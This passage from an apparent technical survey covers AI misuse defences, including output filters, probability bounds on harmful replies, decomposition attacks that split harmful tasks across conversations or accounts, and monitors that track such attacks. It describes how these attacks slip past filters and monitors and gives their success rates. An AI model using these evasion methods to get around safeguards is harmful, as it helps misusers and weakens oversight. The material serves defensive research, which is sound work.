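| gpt-oss-safeguard | A written policy and the text to judge | A verdict and the reasoning behind it |
| Anthropic's biology classifiers | Requests and replies | A decision on whether to switch to a weaker model |
| OpenAI's safe-completion graders | A request and the final reply | A safety score and a helpfulness score |

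The policy makes one exception to judging a reply by its content. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it could give to others. A user who has the same plan but doesn't mention it can still get that information.

Yuan and colleagues compared models on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's replies complied with the policy 9 percentage points more often than o3's when the user's purpose was unclear, and 10 points more often when it was malicious. The models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, the new method improved safety when the purpose was unclear and made little difference otherwise.

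The safety scores came from a model applying OpenAI's policies, so they measure compliance with those policies. Yuan and colleagues also asked people to judge replies without seeing the policies. In the matched pair, these reviewers considered 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the old method, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These results are some evidence that the policies match ordinary judgments of danger, but they don't show how much either model would help someone commit a crime, because the reviewers, like the scoring model, judged only the text.

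### How precise a written rule can be

A definition that an inspector can check should give the same answer whoever checks it. Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this for the technology company Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They asked GPT-5.4 to label 392 test conversations using six definitions of each kind of harm, four of them from published lists. The labels differed between definitions on 0.3% to 2% of conversations for hate speech, but on 20.9% to 58.7% for non-violent crime, because a short paragraph could not settle which crimes to include.

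One of the six was a much longer definition that Berlin and Swanda developed, with exceptions and worked examples, and another was a one-paragraph version of it. The long definition of harassment is over 300 lines long. On real conversations with ChatGPT, different models agreed far more often when they used the long definition than when they used the paragraph. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in 22.9 conversations per thousand with the paragraph, compared with 0.4 per thousand with the long definition.

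They also labelled the user's intent separately from the content of the conversation. Someone who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague has shown harmful intent even if the model refuses. Someone who asks for a summary of a forum thread may have no such intent, but the summary can still contain abuse from the thread. With separate labels instead of a single one for "harassment", a company could block the abusive summary and report the user who requested the defamatory message to its security team.

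Three leading models still disagreed 191 times under the long definitions. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements by hand. In most of the sample, different parts of the definition supported different answers, and a person could choose between those answers only by making an assumption about how suspicious to be of the user. Berlin and Swanda had tried to specify the right level of suspicion in the definitions, but the models interpreted it differently.

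### The set of permitted strings

All these rules, however long, divide texts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They therefore fit the filter that Glukhov and colleagues describe, which replaces any string x outside the permitted set P with a permitted string x′:

f(x) = x if x ∈ P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise, where x′ ∈ P

If the filter also checks the request, x can stand for the request and the reply together. The formula doesn't guarantee that anyone can determine which strings belong to P. Glukhov and colleagues argue that this is sometimes impossible, particularly when the string is a computer program.

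They rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a filter has to block programs that delete a user's files. Someone could take any harmless calculation and add an instruction to delete the files when it finishes. The combined program deletes files only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect filter could tell whether any calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

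Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, since real computers have limited memory and models write programs of limited length. They argue that the practical problem is still hard, citing the difficulty of detecting viruses. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a filter would never let a harmful program through, but it would block many useful ones.

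### When the reader may hold a codebook

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, which applies to ordinary text of limited length. It starts from the reasonable requirement that if a text is forbidden, a disguised version should also be forbidden for any user who can undo the disguise. For example, translating the sauce company's recipe into French does not hide it from someone who reads French.

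They assume that the model can apply any reversible disguise a user asks for, and that the filter does not know which disguises the user can undo. They then prove that P must contain either every string or none. Suppose P contains the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon" but not the recipe. A codebook could swap the two, so that the ferry sentence stands for the recipe and vice versa. The model may have used that codebook, and the user may have a copy, so the filter has to forbid the ferry sentence. The same argument applies to every other sentence in P, so if the filter forbids even one string, it has to forbid them all.

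The proof is valid, but the requirement it starts from covers two different situations. In one, a customer who doesn't know which wood the company uses agrees on a code with the assistant before asking. "The ferry leaves at noon" will mean cherry, "at one" will mean oak and "at two" will mean apple. Nobody needs to know the answer to write this code. If the assistant follows it and sends the noon sentence, the customer's belief in cherry rises from a third to near certainty.

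The codebook in the proof pairs the ferry sentence with the whole recipe, so its writer already had the recipe. A user who has the codebook can read the recipe there and learns nothing more from the assistant's ferry sentence. Glukhov and colleagues similarly concede that a model that outputs single letters gives nothing new to a user who knows how to arrange them into a forbidden text, because that user must already know the text.

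In an intermediate case, a codebook might pair each of a thousand plausible recipes with its own harmless sentence. Its owner would not know which recipe was real until the assistant sent one of the sentences, which could provide up to about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000). How much the ferry sentence reveals therefore depends on what the user already knew and what the assistant would have written if the recipe had been different. Neither appears in the sentence, so readers cannot tell from the text alone whether it is safe to release.

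The theorem's conclusion that a filter must forbid everything depends on allowing for every conceivable codebook. If a company knew of k disguises that users could undo, and users applied only one to any text, it could forbid the dangerous texts and their disguised versions. This would forbid at most k + 1 times as many strings as before, which could still be a tiny fraction of all strings. However, users can invent new disguises.

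However, a user normally has to explain a new disguise to the model, and a filter can read that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover filters that examine requests and replies together, although such a filter might have to work out what a complicated set of instructions does. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that evaluate each reply in the context of the conversation, because earlier classifiers that examined replies alone were more vulnerable.

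Output filters also have limits that do not depend on codebooks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some models could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

### What a probability bound guarantees

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a company might ask how likely a model is to break an output rule. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study this probability for one fixed request in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They assume an *oracle* that labels any reply harmful (1) or harmless (0), and write p for the probability that the model's reply is labeled harmful.

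The simplest way to estimate p, the probability of a harmful reply, is to collect n replies and count the harmful ones. If there are none, a standard formula gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), with 95% confidence. A hundred harmless replies show only that p is probably below 3.6%. To bring the limit below one in a million, a company would need about 3.7 million harmless replies.

Nazeri and colleagues add a way to find a lower limit when harmful replies are rare. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and anyone with access to its calculations can see the probability of each choice. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of any opening. The search adds up the chances of the openings it finds that the oracle classifies as harmful. This total can never exceed p, because each opening covers a separate share of the possible replies. The search uses the model's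 internal activity to guess where harmful replies are likely, and a bad guess makes the lower limit less informative but never false.

Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, a small model, a request about explosives. Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on p, the model's probability of breaking the rule. The search showed that p was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. This lower limit is certain, but a company that wants to show a model is safe needs the upper limit, which is weaker and still comes from ordinary sampling.

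The search can also miss most of the replies that break the rule. When a larger model was given a request about robbing banks, 8.6% of its sampled replies broke the rule at one setting, but the search gave a guaranteed minimum of only about four in a billion.

The implications of either limit for safety depend on the oracle, which Nazeri and colleagues leave almost entirely open. It can be a list of forbidden words, a classifier or a human moderator. In most of their experiments, it was a short list of words. For the request about explosives, any reply that named one of three chemicals counted as harmful. One of the three was acetic acid, which makes vinegar sour, so the oracle would also have labeled a reply harmful if it named the acid to explain what vinegar is. One reply that it did label harmful wrongly listed the explosive as one of its own ingredients.

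Nazeri and colleagues require that once the beginning of a reply is harmful, the whole reply is harmful, whatever comes after. Any list of forbidden words meets this requirement, but the requirement suits some other rules badly. Under a rule against stating false accusations, for example, a model that repeats an accusation in order to refute it would break the rule before reaching the refutation.

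A better oracle would make p more meaningful, but the method cannot detect what the oracle misses. The probability of a truly harmful reply is at most p plus the probability of a harmful reply that the oracle labels harmless, and Nazeri and colleagues do not bound the second term. An oracle that searched for the hidden PIN would have given a p of zero to the lists from which Bhardwaj and colleagues' adversary recovered PINs.

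The bound also applies to only one request. Nazeri and colleagues hope to extend it to a range of requests, but an average over typical requests would still be of little use against an adversary who searches for the worst one.

### Where output rules work well

Output rules have practical advantages over a limit on inference. Safe-completion training needs a score for every reply the model writes, and a grader can provide one from the request and the reply. A value of ε describes a whole mechanism, so nobody can calculate one for a single reply.

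The checks can also require little computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its improved system adds about 1% to computation. The system runs a quick check of the model's internal activity on every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier.

Written rules make mistakes easier to trace. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports which rule a request seems to break and its confidence in that result, so a developer can count false alarms for each rule. Berlin and Swanda used disagreements between models to find and rewrite unclear passages in their definitions. A judge model's explanation is less reliable evidence. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy.

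Output rules are most suitable when the text itself does the harm. A slur hurts the person it targets even if they have heard it many times before. A chatbot that repeats a false rumour gives the subject of the rumour reason to complain, even if the reader already knew it. Neither would count as harm under a semantic definition that compared what readers knew before and after seeing the output. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build wherever harmful text is easy to recognise.

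But such text can be hard to recognise. Threatening harassment had the lowest score of any category in OpenAI's tests, and the models in Berlin and Swanda's study often differed in how they classified slurs in educational discussions. An inspector judging a claim of defamation also has to know whether the statement is true. These judgments require facts about the target, the context or the world, but the inspector doesn't have to estimate what a reader could infer by combining the text with other information.

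Berlin and Swanda's study found high agreement on hate speech, which fits this view but is weak evidence for it. They attribute the agreement to the narrowness of the category. Their category of non-violent crime was broader, ranging from copyright infringement to making drugs, and it also mixes different kinds of harm. A pirated chapter is an infringement as soon as the model prints it, while the danger of instructions for making a drug depends on who reads them and what else that person needs to know.

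## Harmful answers assembled from permitted ones

Someone who applies for remote jobs under a false name needs convincing cover letters and good answers to interview questions, and honest applicants ask chatbots for the same help every day. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real fraud in which such applicants used language models at each step of recruitment. Each reply would have looked like ordinary careers advice to a filter that checked it alone.

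Rules about single replies miss harmful answers assembled from permitted ones because their verdicts can't be added up the way the ε values of differentially private releases can. A filter only sorts replies into permitted and forbidden, so knowing that two replies are permitted doesn't tell us what a reader could do with both. The two hospitals had the same problem when their tables, each acceptable on its own, together revealed Ben's flu.

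Glukhov and colleagues described the general case in 2023. A forbidden text may consist of several parts that each belong to the set P of permitted strings. A user who knows how the parts fit together can ask for them in separate conversations and assemble the forbidden text, even though the filter classified every string correctly. Forbidding the parts as well would block many harmless uses, because most of the parts are *dual-use information*, which serves both harmless and harmful purposes. A ban on cover letters, for example, would hinder many more honest applicants than fraudsters.

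Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the effect of using separate conversations. They split two harmful tasks into subtasks and gave the same subtasks to nine models in three ways. An attack counted as successful if the models supplied at least half of what the task required. On average, attacks succeeded in 18.7% of attempts when one request contained all the subtasks, 26% when the subtasks followed one another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each subtask went to a fresh conversation. Results varied widely around these averages, and splitting the task made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents often refused harmful tasks presented whole, but refused the same tasks less often when they were split into parts.

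### Two kinds of adversary

Glukhov and colleagues (2024) argue that most safety tests assume the wrong adversary. These tests assume a *security adversary*, who wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each request has a set of forbidden outputs, and the adversary succeeds if the model's reply is in that set. The model is secure if no request succeeds. Most jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get a model past its restrictions, fit this description. Anyone with a list of the forbidden outputs can check whether the adversary has succeeded, so a syntactic definition guards against this kind of adversary.

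An *inferential adversary* wants to become more confident of the dangerous answer to a particular question. They may never ask the model that question, and they succeed to the extent that its replies to other questions change their beliefs about the answer.

A model can fail against either adversary while resisting the other. The job applicants got what they needed from permitted replies alone. Conversely, someone who tricks a model into reciting dangerous instructions they already know has broken its security without learning anything.

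### A measure of leakage

Glukhov and colleagues score an inferential adversary by *impermissible information leakage*. If the prior is the adversary's belief in the dangerous answer before the exchange and the posterior is the belief afterwards, then

leakage = posterior × log(posterior / prior)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The table shows three cases.

| Prior | Posterior | Log of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
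|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The first two adversaries have both multiplied their belief by nine, so they would count as equally dangerous under the logarithm alone. But the second still thinks the right answer is almost certainly wrong and is unlikely to act on it, so Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the posterior. The third adversary ends up as confident as the first but was nearly that confident already, so the model bears little responsibility. The measure adds up the leakage for each dangerous answer to a question and leaves out the harmless ones, so a model that convinces an adversary of something false and harmless has not failed.

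Weighting by the posterior works best when the adversary has no easy way to test a guess. A thief who narrows a four-digit PIN from 10,000 possibilities to 100 gains only 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05 nats, by this measure, but can open the safe if it allows a hundred attempts.

Scoring replies separately can also understate the total. Suppose one reply raises a belief from 0.1 to 0.3 and a later one raises it from 0.3 to 0.9. The separate scores are 0.33 and 0.99, which add up to 1.32, but the score for both replies together is 1.98. The separate scores add up to less because the first one uses a posterior of 0.3 rather than the final 0.9. To get the right total, a company has to compare the adversary's belief before the first reply with the belief after the last, so it has to know which replies went to the same person.

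### The 2024 experiment

To apply the measure, Glukhov and colleagues needed questions with a known dangerous answer and an adversary whose beliefs they could observe. They took the questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous work in biology, chemistry and computing. They used a small language model as the adversary and treated the probability it gave to the correct option as its belief.

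The adversary could question a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, through a filter, Llama Guard 3, which checked every request and reply. The researchers kept only questions that this filter classified as unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. One adversary was Mistral 7B, which had no safety training, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B, which had some. In each attack, the adversary asked the larger model six related questions and then returned to the original one. For comparison, the same adversaries used PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak that keeps rewording a request until the target answers it.

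| Adversary and subject | Leakage, related questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, related questions | Flags per attack, jailbreak | p-value for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 | 0.034 |
| Mistral, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 | 0.317 |
| Llama, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.0055 |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.0004 |

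Related questions leaked more than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. They also set off the filter less often. Llama's related questions in biology raised about one flag in every 33 attacks. The paper does not state the base of its logarithms, but if they are natural, a leakage of 0.95 corresponds to an adversary's confidence in the right answer rising from 25% to about 81%.

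The choice of questions put the jailbreak at a disadvantage, because it had to get a clear answer to a question the filter was certain to flag. Glukhov and colleagues suggest this as one reason for its poor results. The comparison shows that a filter can block a question and still let the answer through in pieces, but it is weaker evidence about which attack works better in general.

### What multiple-choice questions leave out

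A multiple-choice test includes the dangerous answer among its options, so the adversary only has to recognise it, whereas someone with a real project has to come up with it. The format also limits the score, since an adversary who starts with four equally likely options can't gain more than ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Picking the right option requires no practical skill, and only trials with people can measure whether a model helps them do something.

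The experiment's counterfactual baseline was a small model working from memory. A person with a search engine might have started with a much higher prior and so learned less from the larger model.

Developers may not have wanted to withhold these answers. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models with strong safety training, answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. An adversary gains nothing by splitting up a question that a model will answer directly, and in Brown and colleagues' tests on WMDP, splitting questions lowered accuracy.

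### Questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues built a test from questions that a well-guarded model refuses and a weak model cannot answer. They define *uplift* as the share of harmful questions an adversary gets right with help from a guarded strong model, minus the share that a weak, unguarded model gets right alone. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful, producing 4,800 candidates. The researchers kept those that three strong models answered the same way, Claude refused to answer, and weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained. No expert had to confirm the answers, so a mistake that all three strong models shared would have passed as correct.

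The table shows the share of these questions that the adversary got right with four of the seven strong models. The jailbreak column gives the best result from four methods.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

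Splitting the question helped most with GPT-5, the model that refused most consistently, and had no advantage with models that were easier to jailbreak, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uplift from GPT-5 is smaller than the jump from 1.3%, because refusals counted as wrong answers, while the weak model alone did about as well as guessing. GPT-5 also refused about half of the smaller questions, so many of the pieces were not permitted. The gains were smaller in cybersecurity than in biology.

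The same study tested whether a filter could distinguish between requests derived from these questions and similar ones derived from the original WMDP questions. The score is how often the filter ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Llama Guard, reading one request at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

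### Keeping a record of each user

A company can recover some of the missing evidence by reviewing all of a user's requests. Brown and colleagues' monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and passed them to a judge model. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score for split questions rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A simpler monitor that kept only the latest requests did badly when users also asked many harmless questions, because these displaced the suspicious ones. The first monitor partly avoided this problem, but large numbers of harmless questions still caused many more false alarms.

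Isak and Dressman propose an inventory for each user. Experts list the components of each kind of harm in advance, and the monitor permanently records which components the user has obtained. It raises an alarm when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components for any one harm. Harmless conversations add nothing, so they can't dilute the evidence. Like the running total of ε that a publisher keeps, the inventory lets the company stop before the total gets too high. But the inventory covers only harms that the experts thought of, unlike a total of ε, which covers every inference anyone might draw.

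A monitor with a complete record still has to decide when to intervene. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested the timing of monitors' alarms on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of agents at work. They marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that accomplished the harmful goal. A monitor got credit only if its first alarm fell inside the window. They allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

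On tasks that users had split into parts, a monitor that judged the whole conversation so far detected 95.6% of the harmful transcripts, but its first alarm came within the window in at most 16.6%. A monitor given the same information but judging only the agent's latest action detected 94.3% and raised the alarm on time in up to 43.3%. The best of the 17 configurations was on time in about half of the harmful transcripts.

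Most of the badly timed alarms were too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm by themselves. Early alarms are a problem because a company that acts on one cuts off a user who has so far received only what the rules permit, the same drawback that made forbidding the parts unattractive. With most models, the monitors that judged actions also raised alarms on 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, apparently because the conversation sounded dangerous.

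These results come from artificial data. One model, Gemma 4, wrote the agents' side of every split-up task, and other models marked where the harm began. Each transcript also contained the whole attack, an advantage the monitors would often lack in practice.

### When the requests come from many accounts

An adversary can keep each account's record short by spreading requests across several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the 2025 test, describes a monitor for this case. It groups similar requests from all accounts and passes the suspicious groups to a judge model. To test it, the researchers had agents solve cybersecurity exercises in small pieces, each from a separate account, and hid these attacks among harmless conversations.

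| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Attacks caught by the new monitor | Attacks caught by a standard monitor | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87% | 75% | 2–3% |
| 100 | 66% | 55% | 1.5% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests. The monitor raised false alarms on 1.5% of the 27,200 harmless conversations, or about 400, which is more than the 272 harmful conversations hidden among them. Real services probably have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop them try many similar versions from different accounts.

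The harmless conversations in this test were mostly about ordinary programming and web use. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied a harder case, in which innocent users ask for the same pieces as the adversary. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful whole. They might belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the requests, accounts and timing look the same either way, a monitor that sees only those things must treat both cases the same way, so it will either let the adversary through or block the strangers.

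Sun and colleagues calculate how many innocent requests the service must block to stop an adversary it cannot distinguish from innocent users. Suppose ten innocent users request each piece that the adversary requests. The service can stop the attack for certain by choosing one piece and blocking all eleven requests for it, ten of which are innocent. If it does this half the time, it blocks five innocent requests on average, and the adversary succeeds half the time. If the service blocks B innocent requests on average, the adversary's lowest possible success rate is 1 − B/10. An adversary who can try again after being blocked succeeds more often.

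To test this, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that models refuse, and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. They tried eight practical monitors, including an adaptation of the one by Brown and colleagues. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Each adversary had only one attempt in the main test, yet the best monitor that stayed within both limits let 97.6% of attacks through, and the adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor stopped none.

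They also gave one monitor an exact list of which piece each request would supply, to rule out errors about meaning. With a separate tally for each account, it missed every attack that used a new account for each request. Keeping a single tally for everyone stopped every attack but also blocked 22% of innocent requests. A better judge model would not solve this problem, because the monitor already had the correct meaning of every request and lacked only information about who would combine the answers.

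How much this matters in practice depends on who else asks for the pieces. Sun and colleagues constructed their innocent requests for the test, and there is no public data on how often real users make similar ones from new accounts. If innocent users mostly have long-standing accounts, a service can reasonably be more suspicious of new ones. In the most favourable arrangement Sun and colleagues tried, an ideal monitor blocked only 0.8% of the innocent requests and stopped every attack by adversaries who had one attempt per piece. Adversaries with two attempts succeeded 37% of the time, and those with sixteen succeeded 92% of the time.

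Real adversaries may also leave traces that link their accounts or conversations. Brown and colleagues cite an espionage campaign against thirty targets, in which the attackers gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Sun and colleagues suggest strengthening such links with identity checks, payment requirements or a cost for opening new accounts. Each would also make the service less private or harder to use for other users.

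### Other providers and prior knowledge

Even a company that could link all its accounts would have no record of what its users ask competitors. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a monitor that searches past requests for ones with the same hidden goal, and lists other providers and anonymous sessions among the gaps in the monitor's coverage.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, had already shown why this gap matters. They gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weak model that anyone can download. On one set of programming tasks, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. The company running the strong model would have had a complete record of that model's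 part and found nothing harmful in it. The weak model can run on the adversary's computer, where no company keeps a record.

A company's records also don't show what a user knew beforehand. Isak and Dressman's inventory starts out empty for every user, even though users have prior knowledge. If a harm has ten components and the alarm goes off at five, someone who has learned six from books needs only four from the model and will never set it off. In the leakage measure, such a person has a higher prior. Glukhov and colleagues could read the prior directly because their adversary was a language model, but a company has to make assumptions about what its customers already believe.

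## Limiting how much dangerous information a model gives away

Any limit on what adversaries can learn from a model has to account for what they already believed. Glukhov and colleagues built assumptions about those beliefs into a definition they call *information censorship*, the closest counterpart to differential privacy for dangerous knowledge. A company that adopted it would limit how far the model's replies could shift an adversary's beliefs, on average, towards the answer to a dangerous question, rather than forbid particular replies.

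### Expected leakage

The leakage score multiplies the adversary's posterior by the logarithm of posterior over prior, so it measures an exchange that has already taken place. A guarantee has to cover future replies, which are partly random. Glukhov and colleagues therefore define the *expected leakage* as the average score over all possible replies, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a question has eight possible answers, each of which would be dangerous if it were right, and an adversary thinks all eight equally likely. A model that always gives the right answer raises the adversary's belief in that answer from 1/8 to 1. The leakage is 1 × ln 8, or about 2 nats, whichever answer is right, so the expected leakage is also about 2 nats. If the model tossed a coin before each reply and stayed silent on tails, the expected leakage would be about 1 nat.

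To apply the definition, a company lists the dangerous questions and the dangerous answers to each. It also chooses a set of priors, Φ, to represent what adversaries might believe beforehand. A mechanism satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship for a dangerous question if

expected leakage from the replies to x₁, …, x_k ≤ ε

for every prior in Φ and every choice of k requests x₁ to x_k. The requests can be about anything, so the limit covers an adversary who never asks the dangerous question itself. This ε is an amount of information in nats, whereas the ε in differential privacy limits a ratio of probabilities.

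The definition fixes all k requests in advance, but in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, the adversary asked three questions, read the replies and then chose three more. The guarantee does not formally cover that attack. Rewording the definition to include it would be easy, but satisfying the new definition might be harder.

### Why misleading replies cannot offset revealing ones

A single reply can have negative leakage. If an adversary's belief in a dangerous answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the leakage is 0.1 × ln 0.2, or −0.16 nats. But Jensen's inequality implies that a company can't cancel out its revealing replies with misleading ones if the adversary follows Bayes's rule and knows how the mechanism behaves.

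Write p for the adversary's prior in one dangerous answer and X for the posterior, which depends on the reply. The possible posteriors must average out to the prior, so E[X] = p. (An adversary who expected to be more convinced tomorrow should already be more convinced today.) The leakage from a reply is f(X), where f(x) = x ln(x/p). This function curves upwards, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of such a function is at least its value at the average:

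E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) = f(p) = p ln 1 = 0

The total over the dangerous answers is also at least zero. In the example, the belief of 0.5 might be equally likely to rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.1. The two scores are 0.53 and −0.16, which average 0.18 nats.

The proof relies on posteriors averaging out to the prior, which holds only when the average covers everything the adversary thinks might be true. But the model may already contain the right answer. Suppose the adversary assigns 1% probability to a dangerous answer and 99% to a harmless one, and the model always outputs the right answer. From the adversary's perspective, there is a 1% chance of leaking ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and a 99% chance that the dangerous answer is wrong, which counts as zero leakage. The expected leakage is only 0.046 nats, but if the dangerous answer is right, the model reveals it every time.

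When only one answer is dangerous, an average of this kind cannot exceed 1/e, or about 0.37 nats, so a limit of 0.4 would let the model answer outright. Glukhov and colleagues define expected leakage using the probabilities of the mechanism's replies, which would give 4.6 nats here. But their proof works only with the probabilities that the adversary expects, so a company would have to choose between the two versions. The example with eight dangerous answers avoids this problem because the leakage is the same whichever answer is right.

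### Adding up the leakage

Checking every possible set of k requests is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem. If the expected leakage from any single reply is at most ε, then

expected leakage from k replies ≤ kε + dependence term

The dependence term measures how much each reply reveals about the earlier ones to someone who already knows the answer to the dangerous question. For the sauce recipe, it is zero, because someone who knows the recipe can predict what the assistant will say about wood, brine, pear and barrels, so the replies reveal nothing new about one another. The total leak is therefore at most the sum of what each reply leaks.

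The dependence term isn't always zero. Suppose the dangerous fact is the last digit of a safe's code, which is the last digit of the sum of two random digits that the model knows. If the model reveals one of these digits in each of two replies, neither reply leaks anything on its own, because either digit alone leaves all ten possibilities equally likely. Together they reveal the last digit of the code, for a leakage of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Someone who already knew that last digit could work out the second random digit from the first, so the dependence term is also 2.3 nats. The theorem therefore gives the right total, all of which comes from the dependence term.

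Glukhov and colleagues adapted the theorem from *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022), which gives a general limit on the dependence term. Each reply after the first adds at most the logarithm of the number of possible replies. That is 0.7 nats for a yes-or-no reply and more than a thousand nats for a hundred words from a vocabulary of 50,000. In the example, 2 nats were enough to give away everything, so a company that wanted a useful limit would have to show that the dependence term is small for its own model.

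The Pufferfish privacy framework lets a publisher list the secrets to protect and the priors to protect them against, much as information censorship does. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly such definitions can fail when someone runs a mechanism twice. In a version of the paper's example, a hospital wants to hide whether Dev has diabetes. Its program prints two complete sets of records, one in which he has diabetes and one in which he doesn't. One set is real, and the other is a decoy that the program makes up anew on each run. A reader can't tell which is which, so the reader's belief about Dev doesn't change and the leakage is zero. But if the program runs again, the real set stays the same and the decoy changes, so comparing the two outputs reveals the real records of every patient in the hospital.

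Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish guarantees add up reliably, and still hold after further processing, only if the mechanism also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. Their proof applies to limits on every output, so it does not directly apply to limits on an average. But the hospital's program is a counterexample for both kinds of limit, because one run leaves the reader's beliefs about Dev unchanged.

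### Answering one request in a hundred

To show that a mechanism can satisfy their definition, Glukhov and colleagues borrow the idea of randomised response from surveys. Their program returns the model's reply with probability t and an empty string otherwise. They set

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage that any single request could cause)

or t = 1 if the fraction is larger than 1. The empty string leaks nothing, because it is equally likely whatever the right answer is. Multiplying the probability of every real reply by t therefore brings the expected leakage down to ε or less.

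If the largest leakage is 2 nats and the company wants ε to be 0.02, the model answers 1% of requests. The same t applies to every request, so the model also leaves 99% of harmless questions unanswered, such as how long to boil an egg.

A user can ask again. After 100 attempts, the chance of having received the dangerous answer at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The composed limit is then 100 × 0.02 = 2 nats. The adversary had only 2 nats to gain, so the limit no longer rules anything out.

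| ε for each reply | Requests answered | Chance of getting the answer in 100 attempts | Composed limit after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | almost 100% | 20 nats |
| 0.02 | 1% | 63% | 2 nats |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2 nats |
| 0.0002 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.02 nats |

The last row offers real protection if the company cuts every user off after 100 attempts, but an honest user would need an average of 10,000 attempts to get one reply.

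The company would also have to know the most that any request could leak, for any prior in Φ. For a count of patients, the corresponding figure is the sensitivity, which is one because adding or removing a patient changes the count by at most one. For a language model, finding the figure would mean searching every text that anyone could type, and nobody knows how to do that. If a company assumed 2 nats and the true figure was 4, the model could leak twice as much as promised.

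The company could do better by answering more often when a request seems harmless, if it could limit the leakage from each request separately. But the chance of a refusal must not depend on what the answer is, or a refusal will leak information, as it did when the sauce company's assistant refused to discuss cherry wood. Glukhov and colleagues also allow other safe texts in place of the empty string. These should come from a fixed list, because Fairoze and colleagues found traces of secrets in harmless text that models wrote themselves.

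### What honest users lose

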